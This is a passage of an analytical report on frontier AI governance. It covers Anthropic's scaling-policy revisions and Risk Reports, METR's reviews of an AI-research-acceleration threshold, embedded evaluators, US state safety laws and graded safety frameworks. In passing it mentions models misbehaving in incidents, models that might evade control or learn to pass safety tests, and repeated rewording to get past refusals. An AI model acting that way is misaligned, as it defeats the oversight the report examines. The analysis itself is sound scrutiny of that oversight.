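4. They send their decision, the report and the internal comments to the Board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body independent of Anthropic's shareholders.
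5. Anthropic publishes a version with sensitive details removed, and discloses that it has removed them.

The Board and the Trust thus normally hear about a decision after the chief executive has made it. But both must approve the report when "marginal risk" plays a major role in a decision to go ahead. This is the argument that Anthropic's models add relatively little danger because other companies' models already pose similar risks. The extra scrutiny makes sense, since every company in a race can make the same argument. However, the policy does not say who decides whether the argument played a major role, so the people who want to use it may also decide whether they need approval.

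If Anthropic relies on an argument about marginal risk while the danger from the industry as a whole is high, it must also compare its models and safeguards with those of competitors. The report must explain the benefits of continuing and describe what the company has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

In every report, Anthropic must state whether it believes it has crossed any of its thresholds and whether it meets the matching recommendations for the industry. It must also review changes in safeguards, missed Roadmap goals and decisions to use new models internally since the last report, and consider whether those decisions still seem reasonable.

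Looking back in this way is useful, but it cannot stop a decision the company has already made. Anthropic publishes the reports on a regular schedule, not before each release. If it releases a much more capable model between reports, it must provide extra analysis, but that analysis does not have to go through the same five steps.

Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, is substantial, with more than sixty pages on misaligned models in high-stakes settings. These pages include eight numbered claims, a discussion of the limits of the report's own argument and a review of the assessment by Claude, the company's model. The report also lists recent changes to the policy, including both revised thresholds.

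### When outsiders must review a report

Anthropic says it wants regular outside review but requires it only for heavily redacted reports on models past the threshold for automating AI research. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the Board and the Trust can each decide that the public version leaves out too much. Anthropic itself decides whether it has met the threshold, and announced in November 2026 that it had.

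Reviewers need experience with dangerous-capability tests, including the ways such tests can mislead. They cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the people doing the review cannot have close personal relationships with its employees. Reviewers should also have reasons to be candid, which excludes organisations whose success depends entirely on continuing to work with AI companies.

Anthropic must show reviewers almost everything and asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. The reviewers assess the evidence and reasoning, say where they disagree, and judge whether the removed material affects those disagreements. Confidentiality rules limit what they can reveal, but Anthropic cannot otherwise restrict their criticism.

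The outside reviewers' opinion can embarrass the company but cannot block a model. It may also come late, because Anthropic only has to send reviewers the report within a week of sending it to the Board and the Trust, who usually receive it after the chief executive has approved it. Anthropic hopes to complete outside reviews before the Board and the Trust consider a report, and may eventually require this.

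Karnofsky gave two reasons for requiring a review only under narrow conditions. Reviewers would have high credibility and access to secrets, so Anthropic would find it hard to answer an unfair review in public. The company also had little experience with such reviews and was struggling to find organisations with the right expertise and no conflicts of interest. He admitted that the threshold for requiring a review should ideally be somewhat lower, and that it was so high partly because the team ran out of time to refine it.

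### Four revisions in five months

After version 3.0, Anthropic revised the policy every four to six weeks until July. These revisions changed both thresholds and procedures, as the table shows.

| Version | Thresholds | Procedures that became stricter | Procedures that became looser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 (April 2) | "Doubling" means overall AI progress, not researchers' productivity | None | Staff who criticise a draft report need not be separate reviewers |
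| 3.2 (April 29) | None | The Trust approves outside reviewers, can request a review and gets regular briefings | None |
| 3.3 (May 26) | New definition for novel chemical and biological weapons | None | Fewer models require an extra analysis between reports |
| 3.4 (July 8) | AI that only offsets a slowdown in progress does not count | Anthropic must disclose when it removes material from a public report | Fewer employees see the full report; it can be up to 30 days out of date; outside reviewers can divide it between them |

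In version 3.0, the new weapons threshold applied to models that could significantly help a moderately resourced team of experts cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Since version 3.3, the damage only has to be comparable to that of COVID-19, which makes the threshold stricter. But the model now has to replace scarce expertise that a well-funded team could otherwise get only by recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists, which is a harder condition to meet than significant help. It is therefore hard to say whether the threshold became stricter or looser overall, and reasonable people could classify the same model differently under it.

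The threshold for automating AI research changed twice. In version 3.0, a model crossed it if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. This could mean doubling overall progress or doubling what researchers produced, so version 3.1 specified overall progress. Version 3.4 addressed a harder case, where AI tools contribute a lot but other sources of progress slow down and the overall pace stays the same. Anthropic decided not to count this case, because it wanted to identify the start of dramatic self-improvement. The change made the threshold harder to cross in at least one situation, but four months later the company announced that it had crossed the threshold.

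The Trust's new powers are the most important procedural improvement. Under version 3.0, Anthropic chose outside reviewers after consulting the Board and the Trust. It now needs the Trust's approval, so management cannot choose a friendly reviewer on its own. The Trust can also request a review of any Risk Report, even if the usual conditions do not apply.

The most important loosening concerns who can read an unredacted report. In version 3.0, Anthropic promised access to all staff with regular clearance. In version 3.4, it promises access to at least 200 employees, while other staff with regular clearance get a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic explained that some information was too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company. That is a normal security concern, but the policy relies partly on employees who have read the full report to object if the public version hides too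 much. Fewer employees can now do so, which weakens this safeguard against excessive secrecy.

### How firmly the policy fixes its procedures

Anthropic changed its procedures in all four of these versions and its thresholds in three, so the revisions do not show that it has entrenched the procedures more firmly. The Board approves changes to both in the same way, after consulting the Trust, and could remove the Trust's power to approve reviewers. The Trust chooses some of the directors, so it may have more influence than its right to be consulted suggests, but the policy does not give it a veto over amendments.

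Some general duties have lasted longer than any threshold or interval. Anthropic has had a Responsible Scaling Officer since 2023 and has published some account of its assessments since 2024. Risk Reports are too new to have lasted as long. Williams and Freund point out that the information in them broadly matches what California and the European Union expect developers to report. If the Board dropped the reports, Anthropic would still have to do much of the work for regulators, so the law may protect this duty better than the company's policy does.

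The promise to pause may have been the hardest part of the policy to change. Karnofsky began pushing for the new policy in February 2025, and it took a year of what he called long and effortful work, whereas Anthropic could rewrite a reporting rule within weeks. This practical entrenchment protected a substantive promise more than the procedures around it, at least for a while.

About once a year, Anthropic must commission a third party to assess whether it has kept its main procedural commitments. Under the policy, this assessment will "focus on procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The assessor could find, for example, that Anthropic published a report on time and that the right people approved it. The assessment's main scope would not include whether the report's conclusion was correct or whether anyone acted on it. An outside review of a Risk Report does cover the quality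 of its reasoning, but Anthropic does not have to arrange one every year.

### Decisions that changed

The best evidence that the policy has influenced decisions comes from before version 3.0. In May 2025 the old threshold for biological weapons led Anthropic to release Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards, even though it had not established that the model needed them. Karnofsky believes the company would not have made its models so resistant to misuse without something like the policy. Largely because of pressure from the policy, researchers prioritized classifiers, separate AI systems that check conversations for dangerous content. Many teams then had to make the classifiers work in products and deal with customers' complaints. Karnofsky was unsure whether this particular goal was worth the effort.

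In that case, the policy also required particular safeguards, so reporting was not the only source of pressure. The evidence that reporting works without such a requirement is weaker. After Anthropic published its report on the ASL-3 safeguards, Karnofsky often heard colleagues object to changes because they would have to explain them in the next update. This is how a duty to publish reasons should work. But Karnofsky designed the new policy, and he did not identify a decision that such an objection changed.

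In November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), called a broader pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable. He presented the company's recent voluntary actions as first steps towards legislation he was proposing.

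The pause shows that Anthropic was willing to delay releases, nine months after it dropped its promise to do so. It is harder to credit the Risk Report procedure, because since version 3.1 the policy has explicitly allowed the company to pause whenever it sees fit but has required a delay only under the two conditions about competitors. In April, Mowshowitz promised to admit publicly that he was wrong about Anthropic if it ever paused for an extended period in a way that significantly hurt the company. The pause had lasted less than a week, so it was too early to say whether it met his conditions.

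## Outside review of one threshold: METR and Anthropic's "double the rate of progress" line

Anthropic decides for itself whether it has crossed its threshold for automating AI research. METR checked that judgement repeatedly in 2026, and by autumn METR staff were working with Anthropic's internal data. These checks are a demanding test of external review because the threshold is hard to measure and Anthropic controls both the evidence and the decision.

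### What has to double

Anthropic can cross the threshold in two ways. The first is to build a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second, which caused most of the argument in 2026, concerns the pace of progress across its models. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) lists three conditions for it. Anthropic must observe or expect as much progress in one year as it would make in two at the baseline pace. Automated research, rather than extra staff or computing power, must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling. Continuing the trend must also seem likely to bring further acceleration.

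The factor of two sounds precise, but Anthropic has to judge what is plausible, substantial and likely before it can apply the test.

Anthropic rewrote the definition in April because readers could take the February wording to mean doubling what researchers produced. That would have been a much lower bar, as a calculation by Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, makes clear. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, treats a model's capability as the product of its training compute and the gains from better algorithms. The growth rates of the two therefore add up. If training compute grows at rate c and the gains from algorithms at rate m, doubling overall progress without faster growth in compute means that algorithms must improve faster than before by a factor of:

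(2m + c) / m = 2 + c/m

Cotra estimates this factor at roughly 2.5 to 3, but widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size and cause of the speed-up are uncertain. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, labour has to increase by the square of that factor, or about 4 to 9 times. Easy discoveries also run out sooner when research speeds up, so she guesses that researchers would now need to work about ten times faster. Anthropic's staff informally report a factor of about 12.

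On the same assumptions, doubling only the researchers' labour would speed up overall progress by about 20 to 30%. If the February threshold is read as referring to labour alone, Anthropic could have met it while its models were improving only slightly faster than before.

Since the July rewrite, the policy has compared the current pace of progress both with what Anthropic would have expected without significant help from AI and with the fastest extended progress it has seen without that help. As a result, AI that only offsets a slowdown no longer counts. But the company has warned investors that people may lose sight of, and control over, work that AI does for them, which could happen even if progress did not speed up.

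### How the estimate came to be 1.97

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR reviewed that argument in May and concluded that the evidence did not adequately support it.

Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected that the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse and the framing was poor. METR's earlier research had found that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a negative one. More fundamentally, Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating all of it.

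METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because of evidence that emerged after the model's release. That evidence included METR's own tests and the absence of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any key field of research. METR published one review of the report as received and another that anticipated Anthropic's corrections. The review therefore seems to have improved the report, but it came months after the release and gave Anthropic no reason to reverse the release.

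The report also relied heavily on material the public could not see, such as internal test suites and the company's monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the reviewers had seen some of this material but had not considered whether Anthropic was right to leave it out.

METR had asked for more leading indicators, which are measures that reveal a change early. Anthropic used some in its August report, which covered models up to July 15, and said publicly that they indicated an acceleration of "less than a factor of 2". Anthropic was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the speed-up in 2025, but it thought AI was a key reason the faster pace continued.

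METR also read the private version of the August report, in which Anthropic was less sure. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the central estimate in that version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. From the private figures, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

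The public wording was accurate, but 1.97 is only 1.5% below two. That gap is far smaller than the uncertainty in any such estimate, and a reader of the public report could easily have assumed a figure of 1.3. Only someone who had seen both versions could have noticed the problem.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. It also found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold by then. However, Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking it had not. The two organisations disagreed more about how Anthropic had described its distance from the threshold than about the threshold itself.

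### Eleven weeks with Anthropic's data

METR also published its own estimate, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on the same day as the review. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff from August 12 to October 29, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about fifteen employees and examined data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use.

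The data covered unreleased models, but Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the researchers did not have unrestricted access to those models or to the company's internal systems. METR is funded by donations and took no payment for the work. However, Chan and Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, that AI companies give METR access and free tokens, the units in which they sell the use of their models. METR used most of the tokens it got from Anthropic to analyse the data.

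The main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. METR compared how fast scores had risen since October 2025 with how fast they rose between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement, for well-specified tasks | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
| Anthropic's index | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
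| The same index, with other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 |

The confidence interval extends well above and below two, so the index does not show whether Anthropic had crossed the line. METR gave two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks. Most of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, and progress on messier work could be slower.

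The definition also requires that automated research plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. If the 80% estimate is even roughly right, Anthropic easily meets this part of the test.

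Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that recent unreleased internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7, the figure in one of Anthropic's documents, to about 1.9. Someone who looked only at public models could still have argued that the pace had hardly changed apart from a single jump. Mowshowitz was surprised that the result surprised anyone, including METR, whose team had not expected much acceleration.

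Readers could check little of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company told METR it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. The concern is reasonable, since a detailed account of how one company doubled its pace would help competitors do the same. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers can at least see what kinds of evidence are missing.

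Cotra works at METR, but she took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted report. Based on the public version, she thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. She noted that Anthropic had redacted her colleagues' reasons for attributing most of the continuing acceleration to AI. That attribution was, as she understood it, half of what the threshold required, and she had to trust their judgement on it like any other reader of the public version.

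### Vetoes and redactions

METR had worked under different terms two weeks earlier. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed for METR the risk that Anthropic's models might pursue harmful goals of their own. They described their review as relatively lightweight.

| | October 20 review | November 5 assessment |
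|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Anthropic's internal Risk Report | Internal data and about fifteen interviews |
| Anthropic's power over the text | Could veto publication or redact any part | Could redact non-public information |
| What Anthropic redacted | Nothing | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

Anthropic could have suppressed the October review, but it was published in full. Redactions removed most of the best evidence from the other assessment, whose reviewers had better access. The October reviewers had less confidential information to reveal, so the number of redactions is a poor measure of how freely METR could speak.

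The veto is still the worse arrangement. Jurkovic and colleagues made minor changes after hearing from Anthropic but kept all their conclusions, and Anthropic let them publish. But the public may never hear of a review that a company has vetoed, so published reviews are weak evidence of how often a company would use its veto. In November, METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on that material, so readers knew to be cautious.

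### The dispute over embedded evaluators

In September, while METR was working on the assessment, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier developer give a team of outside evaluators the same kind of ongoing access that employees have. The evaluators would check that the company followed its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and its finished models. Amodei named METR as an example, compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, and immediately committed Anthropic to the proposal.

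On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team this access. It was also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic argued that it could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, but that evaluators could see that material and share their evidence and conclusions. It said evaluators should hold no shares in the company they evaluate and not depend on it for money or operations.

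Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not, for reasons of independence, size and authority. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that some of those employees also use. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a company could not legally audit it. METR refuses cash from developers, but the free tokens it receives could be worth millions of dollars.

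Some of METR's funding also traces back to people with a stake in Anthropic. Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic, once supported the organisation from which METR separated. It also funded a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, through which METR more recently received $10 million. Holden Karnofsky, the grant-maker's former chief executive, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. Gyges suspects that the RAND money was always likely to reach METR but admits to having no proof.

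METR has about 35 employees, and Gyges doubts that so few people could even record what a company of thousands does, let alone check it. Anthropic can also end the arrangement whenever it likes, though Gyges considers this less serious than the lack of independence. A bank cannot dismiss its supervisor for asking awkward questions, because the supervisor works for the government. Gyges thinks Anthropic could at least have signed a contract giving a professional auditor enforceable powers.

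METR's conduct is some evidence of its independence. It said publicly that the February evidence was inadequate and the August wording too low, and it disclosed how much Anthropic had redacted in November. A reviewer anxious to please Anthropic would have been gentler. But a finding of rapid progress is not clearly bad for a company about to sell shares to the public, because it raises safety concerns but also gives investors evidence that the product is improving quickly. A conclusion that Anthropic should withdraw a profitable model would be a harder test of both METR's independence and the company's tolerance of outside review.

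METR's review doesn't answer the objection about authority, because its reviewers could only publish an opinion, subject to redaction, and leave others to act on it. METR can reach people who have authority, though. Its president, Chris Painter, gave METR's written testimony on AI agent incidents to the US Senate on September 30. Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena the full November report, which would give legislators the evidence that Anthropic withheld from everyone else.

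Writing in a personal capacity, Cotra (2026) raises a different worry about embedded evaluators in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. She argues that it is too early to concentrate on verifying companies' claims about losing control of AI. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model would try to undermine its developers, and a good score may only mean that training taught the model to do well on the test. The companies' claims are also too vague to confirm or refute, so an evaluator who certified them would add little.

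She would rather have outside investigators produce new evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Competitors could then copy methods that work, which they can rarely learn about privately. Independent scientists, who have much less to gain from fast development than the companies' employees do, could join the debate over standards. Publication would also let people judge the evaluators. If METR investigated a company and published only a verdict, nobody could tell whether it had been careful or had gone easy on the company.

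This last point also bears on Gyges's complaint, because readers worry less about a reviewer's friendships when they can check the reasoning themselves. Publishing the reasoning would not give METR any power to stop a release, however. Cotra accepts that protecting intellectual property will always limit what evaluators can publish. In its earlier investigation of an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, METR published an appendix on its methods but left out its prompts and code. The November assessment fell much further short of her ideal, even though readers especially needed the evidence on that question.

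### A threshold met in advance

In its share prospectus, Anthropic changed its position on the threshold. Zinner recounts that on October 26 the company warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its research until afterwards. A week later it added that this had happened before, and that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10 it announced that it had met the threshold, basing this on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed in current models.

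The day before, Anthropic had said in the documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, that it did not think the model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because this one is about a single model and the other is about a trend.

Using expectations makes sense for this kind of threshold. Benchmark results arrive after the research that produced them, so a company that waited for proof of a doubling would learn of it late. OpenAI followed similar reasoning when it tightened its controls on Astra early.

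However, outsiders are even less able to check a forecast than a measurement. METR could examine the acceleration already visible in Anthropic's data. It also saw forecasts for a future model, but these were among the things it could not describe publicly. Anthropic did not say in the filing which models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. Two days later, Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

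### What the determination triggered

The determination meant that the measures Anthropic had planned for this threshold now applied. One plan is to reach a state the company calls "eyes on everything", in which it would record all critical AI development work and use AI to search the records for security threats and worrying behaviour by people or AI systems. The company told investors that it was still evaluating the implications of meeting the threshold and would publish further reports.

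It is less clear whether the determination triggered mandatory outside review. The policy requires that review when a Risk Report covers a model past the threshold and the public version leaves out too much. Anthropic had determined that its rate of progress would cross the threshold, but it had not said that any particular model had done so. Read literally, the policy would therefore not require outside review of a heavily redacted report on Mythos 5.2, even though Anthropic considers the threshold met. Anthropic could choose a broader reading, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can request a review in any case.

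This gap is a drafting problem, because one way of crossing the threshold concerns progress across many models, while the duty to arrange a review depends on the status of a single model. A developer could be well into the rapid self-improvement that the threshold is supposed to identify before the duty clearly applied.

As late as early November, Anthropic was telling investors that it had not designated any current model as past the threshold, so the usual condition for compulsory review had not applied when METR reviewed the February and August reports. To its credit, Anthropic arranged more outside scrutiny than this part of its policy required, but the extra scrutiny was voluntary and it could have arranged less.

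On November 30, twenty days after the determination, Anthropic announced its pause in general releases. Eadicicco reported that the pause was meant to let safety and security measures keep up. The policy did not require a pause on those grounds. Its two remaining promises to delay apply only if Anthropic has a model at the threshold, and the company had said that its newest released model had probably not reached it.

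### Whether the reviews changed a decision

Given the timing, METR could have influenced Anthropic's determination, which came five days after METR published its findings. Three days before publication, Anthropic warned that it might soon meet the threshold. METR had already finished its work at the company by then, and Anthropic had probably seen its conclusions, since it had the right to redact the text.

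There are other plausible explanations. Anthropic had the same data as METR, and more. US securities law makes a company liable for misleading statements in a prospectus, so Anthropic's lawyers had a strong reason to correct any hint that the threshold was far away. Anthropic also cited what it expected to happen next, whereas METR had mainly measured past progress.

The link to the pause is even weaker. Amodei had called for slower progress on September 12, almost two months before METR published. Cotra notes that by late September, Anthropic and OpenAI had both reported slowing part of their training to improve safety after models misbehaved in a series of incidents. Anthropic therefore already had reasons to pause, though METR's findings may have strengthened the case.

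METR had a clearer effect on what the public knew. Anthropic had already given other signs of acceleration, including its warning to investors and an estimate of at least 1.5 that Mowshowitz found in its September documentation for Claude Opus 5.5. But the November review revealed how close to two the private August figures had been. METR also recommended leading indicators in May, and Anthropic used them in August, although it might have done so anyway.

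Anthropic kept the factor of two throughout but rewrote the definition around it twice, and it could have changed the number as well. The company also decided which evidence METR could see and how much of it METR could publish. METR could change neither the threshold nor the procedure. It fully controlled only whether to criticise, and it criticised the quality of the company's evidence. But METR agreed both times that the models Anthropic already had were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, so the company never had to decide whether to release a model over METR's objection.

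## US state laws and federal bills: a duty to publish a safety framework, with its content left open

Anthropic invited METR to do the reviews and could have ended them, because no US law required them. Three states have since made some of developers' voluntary safety commitments mandatory. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 require the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The laws let each developer decide how capable a model must be before it needs stronger safeguards.

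### What developers must publish and report

The three laws use nearly the same definitions. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, including any later fine-tuning. Most duties fall on large frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

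The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased models and the risks of using models internally. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the formal name of SB 315, covers the same ten subjects but requires a framework to describe only how the developer "approaches" them. New York's wording gives its attorney general a slightly better argument against a framework that mentions all ten subjects without explaining them.

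The bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025 also barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Lawmakers dropped this ban but kept the required procedure when they rewrote the act to bring it closer to California's.

In all three states, a large developer must review its framework every year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. When it releases a new model, it must summarise its risk assessments, their results and how much outsiders were involved. Every three months, or on another agreed schedule, it must send the state a summary of any assessment of risks from using its models internally. It may redact trade secrets and security details from published documents, but must describe what it removed and why.

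The laws differ more in their deadlines and enforcement.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, but framework and audit duties start in 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
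| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The definition of an incident matters more than these deadlines. The theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, counts only if it results in death or injury, so a company could comply with New York's 72-hour deadline without reporting a theft that caused neither.

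### The Illinois audits

SB 315 passed the Illinois Senate by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). These votes are some evidence that people who would disagree about a risk threshold can agree on a procedure. Legislators may also have found the bill easy to support because it does not specify which models are too dangerous.

From 2028, Illinois requires large developers to hire an independent auditor each year. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes this duty as having no equivalent in California or New York. The auditor must have access to people with technical expertise in frontier safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer cannot make payment depend on the audit's result.

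The developer must give the auditor all the material reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of its published documents. It can require auditors to read this material on its premises and take no copies. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's framework and publication duties, explains any material deviations, and assesses the developer's internal controls. The developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

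The law requires a developer to follow its framework, so the auditor has to check whether it did, but does not have to judge whether the framework is any good. A company that promised little and kept its promise could get a clean report, as it could under the yearly compliance check in Anthropic's policy. The audit would still help catch a company that quietly broke serious promises, which outsiders can rarely detect.

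### Who can change the numbers

Only a state's legislature can change the compute, revenue, casualty and damage figures in its law, but officials can recommend changes. California's Department of Technology must advise each year, starting by January 2027, on whether to update the definitions of the models and developers the law covers. New York's officials start making yearly recommendations in 2028, and Illinois's in 2029.

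New York's new AI office, part of the state's Department of Financial Services, can also add reporting and publication duties by regulation, but it has no express power to change the compute or revenue thresholds. The state's procedural requirements are therefore easier to tighten than those thresholds, which is the reverse of procedural entrenchment. The thresholds that trigger safeguards are the easiest to change, because each developer sets its own and only has to publish a reason for changing them.

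As the industry grows, more companies will pass $500 million in revenue, so the revenue threshold will probably widen the law's reach. The compute threshold could become too narrow as algorithms improve. A developer that built a dangerous model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP would fall outside all three laws, however capable the model was.

### Why a developer might promise less

A law that punishes developers for breaking their promises gives them a reason to promise less. Suppose one company writes that it will not release a model that scores above 60% on a certain hacking test until its safeguards pass an outside review. Another writes that it may consider further safeguards where appropriate. If both release the same model with the same weak safeguards, only the first has clearly broken its framework.

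The fines are too small to create much of this incentive on their own. A fine of $1 million is at most 0.2% of a large developer's yearly revenue. If a week's delay would cost a company $35 million in sales, it would save money by breaking its promise and paying the fine, although the damage to its reputation could cost it more.

Larger fines would make companies more likely to keep precise promises, but also less likely to write them. A legislature that raises the fines therefore also needs to set minimum content for frameworks or give someone the power to reject vague ones.

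All three laws ban materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about whether a large developer is following its framework. This makes it risky for a developer to publish an impressive framework and ignore it, but does little to stop a developer from publishing a vague framework that openly promises little.

The laws require a developer to justify changes to its framework, but they do not clearly require it to publish the justification before acting on the change. A developer could loosen a threshold, release a model and publish its reasons four weeks later, though a court might decide that the previously published framework still applied until then. Anthropic's policy does not allow such a delay in publishing a change.

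Companies can also keep their more ambitious promises out of the document they write to comply with the law. Anthropic published a separate compliance framework in December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect, and OpenAI's governance framework serves the same purpose. Researchers at SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management, graded Anthropic's voluntary policy instead of its compliance framework because the voluntary policy was more comprehensive. This difference is consistent with legal duties making companies cautious about what they put in writing, but a company might also want a shorter document because regulators ask for less.

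SB 53 is unlikely to have been the original reason Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. The decision came eight weeks after the law took effect and looks like an example of the same caution, but Holden Karnofsky had begun pushing for the new policy seven months before California's governor signed the law.

### What twelve frameworks promised

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), by SaferAI researchers, is the most detailed test of how much these documents commit a company to do. It grades twelve developers against 65 criteria taken from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The researchers scored each criterion from 0% (no mention) to 100% (an exemplary commitment), and gave "we may consider" a lower score than "we will". They weighted the criteria by importance within four equally weighted areas. One or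 two researchers made the first assessments, and two others checked them for consistency.

The median score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. A company that matched the best score any company achieved on each criterion would score 54% overall, three times the median.

| Area | Median score | Score from combining the best practices |
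|---|---|---|
| Governance: who decides, advises and audits | 20% | 75% |
| Safeguards | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks and setting thresholds | 17% | 39% |

The 18% is a harsh measure because it compares a new industry with fields that have had decades to develop their methods. The 54% is more useful because it includes only commitments that at least one developer has already made. Companies therefore cannot easily dismiss them as impractical, though a small developer may struggle to afford all of them.

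The gap between governance and threshold scores is consistent with the case for fixing decision procedures. Developers know how to write a good procedure, since the best examples combined score 75%, but their best work on thresholds scores 39%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. However, most had not written the procedures down either. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was zero, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit.

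Most companies qualified important steps, including pausing development, with phrases such as "as appropriate", and often left unclear who had the final say. Stelling and colleagues concluded that outsiders would find it hard to predict what a company would do or tell whether it had kept its commitments. They also found that some commitments had weakened over time without a clear justification. The new laws should help with this last problem, because they require developers to justify such changes.

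These grades do not show that the laws caused the vagueness. Companies wrote most of the documents before SB 53 took effect, and the assessment of Anthropic predates the company's 2026 rewrite of its framework. The researchers also graded only the published text, so a careful company that published little would score badly, while one that set its thresholds far too high could score well. Some of the scores depend on judgement, and SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, which came third. The team published its reasoning for all 780 scores, so readers can check G42's grade.

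### xAI's numbers and OpenAI's judgement

Among the twelve, xAI came closest to writing a rule that an outsider could check. Under its August 2025 framework, xAI could release a model only if the model answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries, such as requests for help with biological weapons, and gave dishonest answers less than half the time on MASK. MASK is a public test of whether a model will contradict its own earlier answers when a prompt gives it a reason to lie.

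These are clear rules, but neither is very demanding. If an attacker reworded a forbidden request and each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in n attempts would be:

1 − 0.95^n

The chance that at least one attempt succeeds passes 50% at the fourteenth attempt. This is only a rough guide because real attempts are not independent, but it shows that someone who keeps trying can have a good chance of getting past a model that rarely fails to refuse. The other condition would allow the release of a model that lied on 49% of the test.

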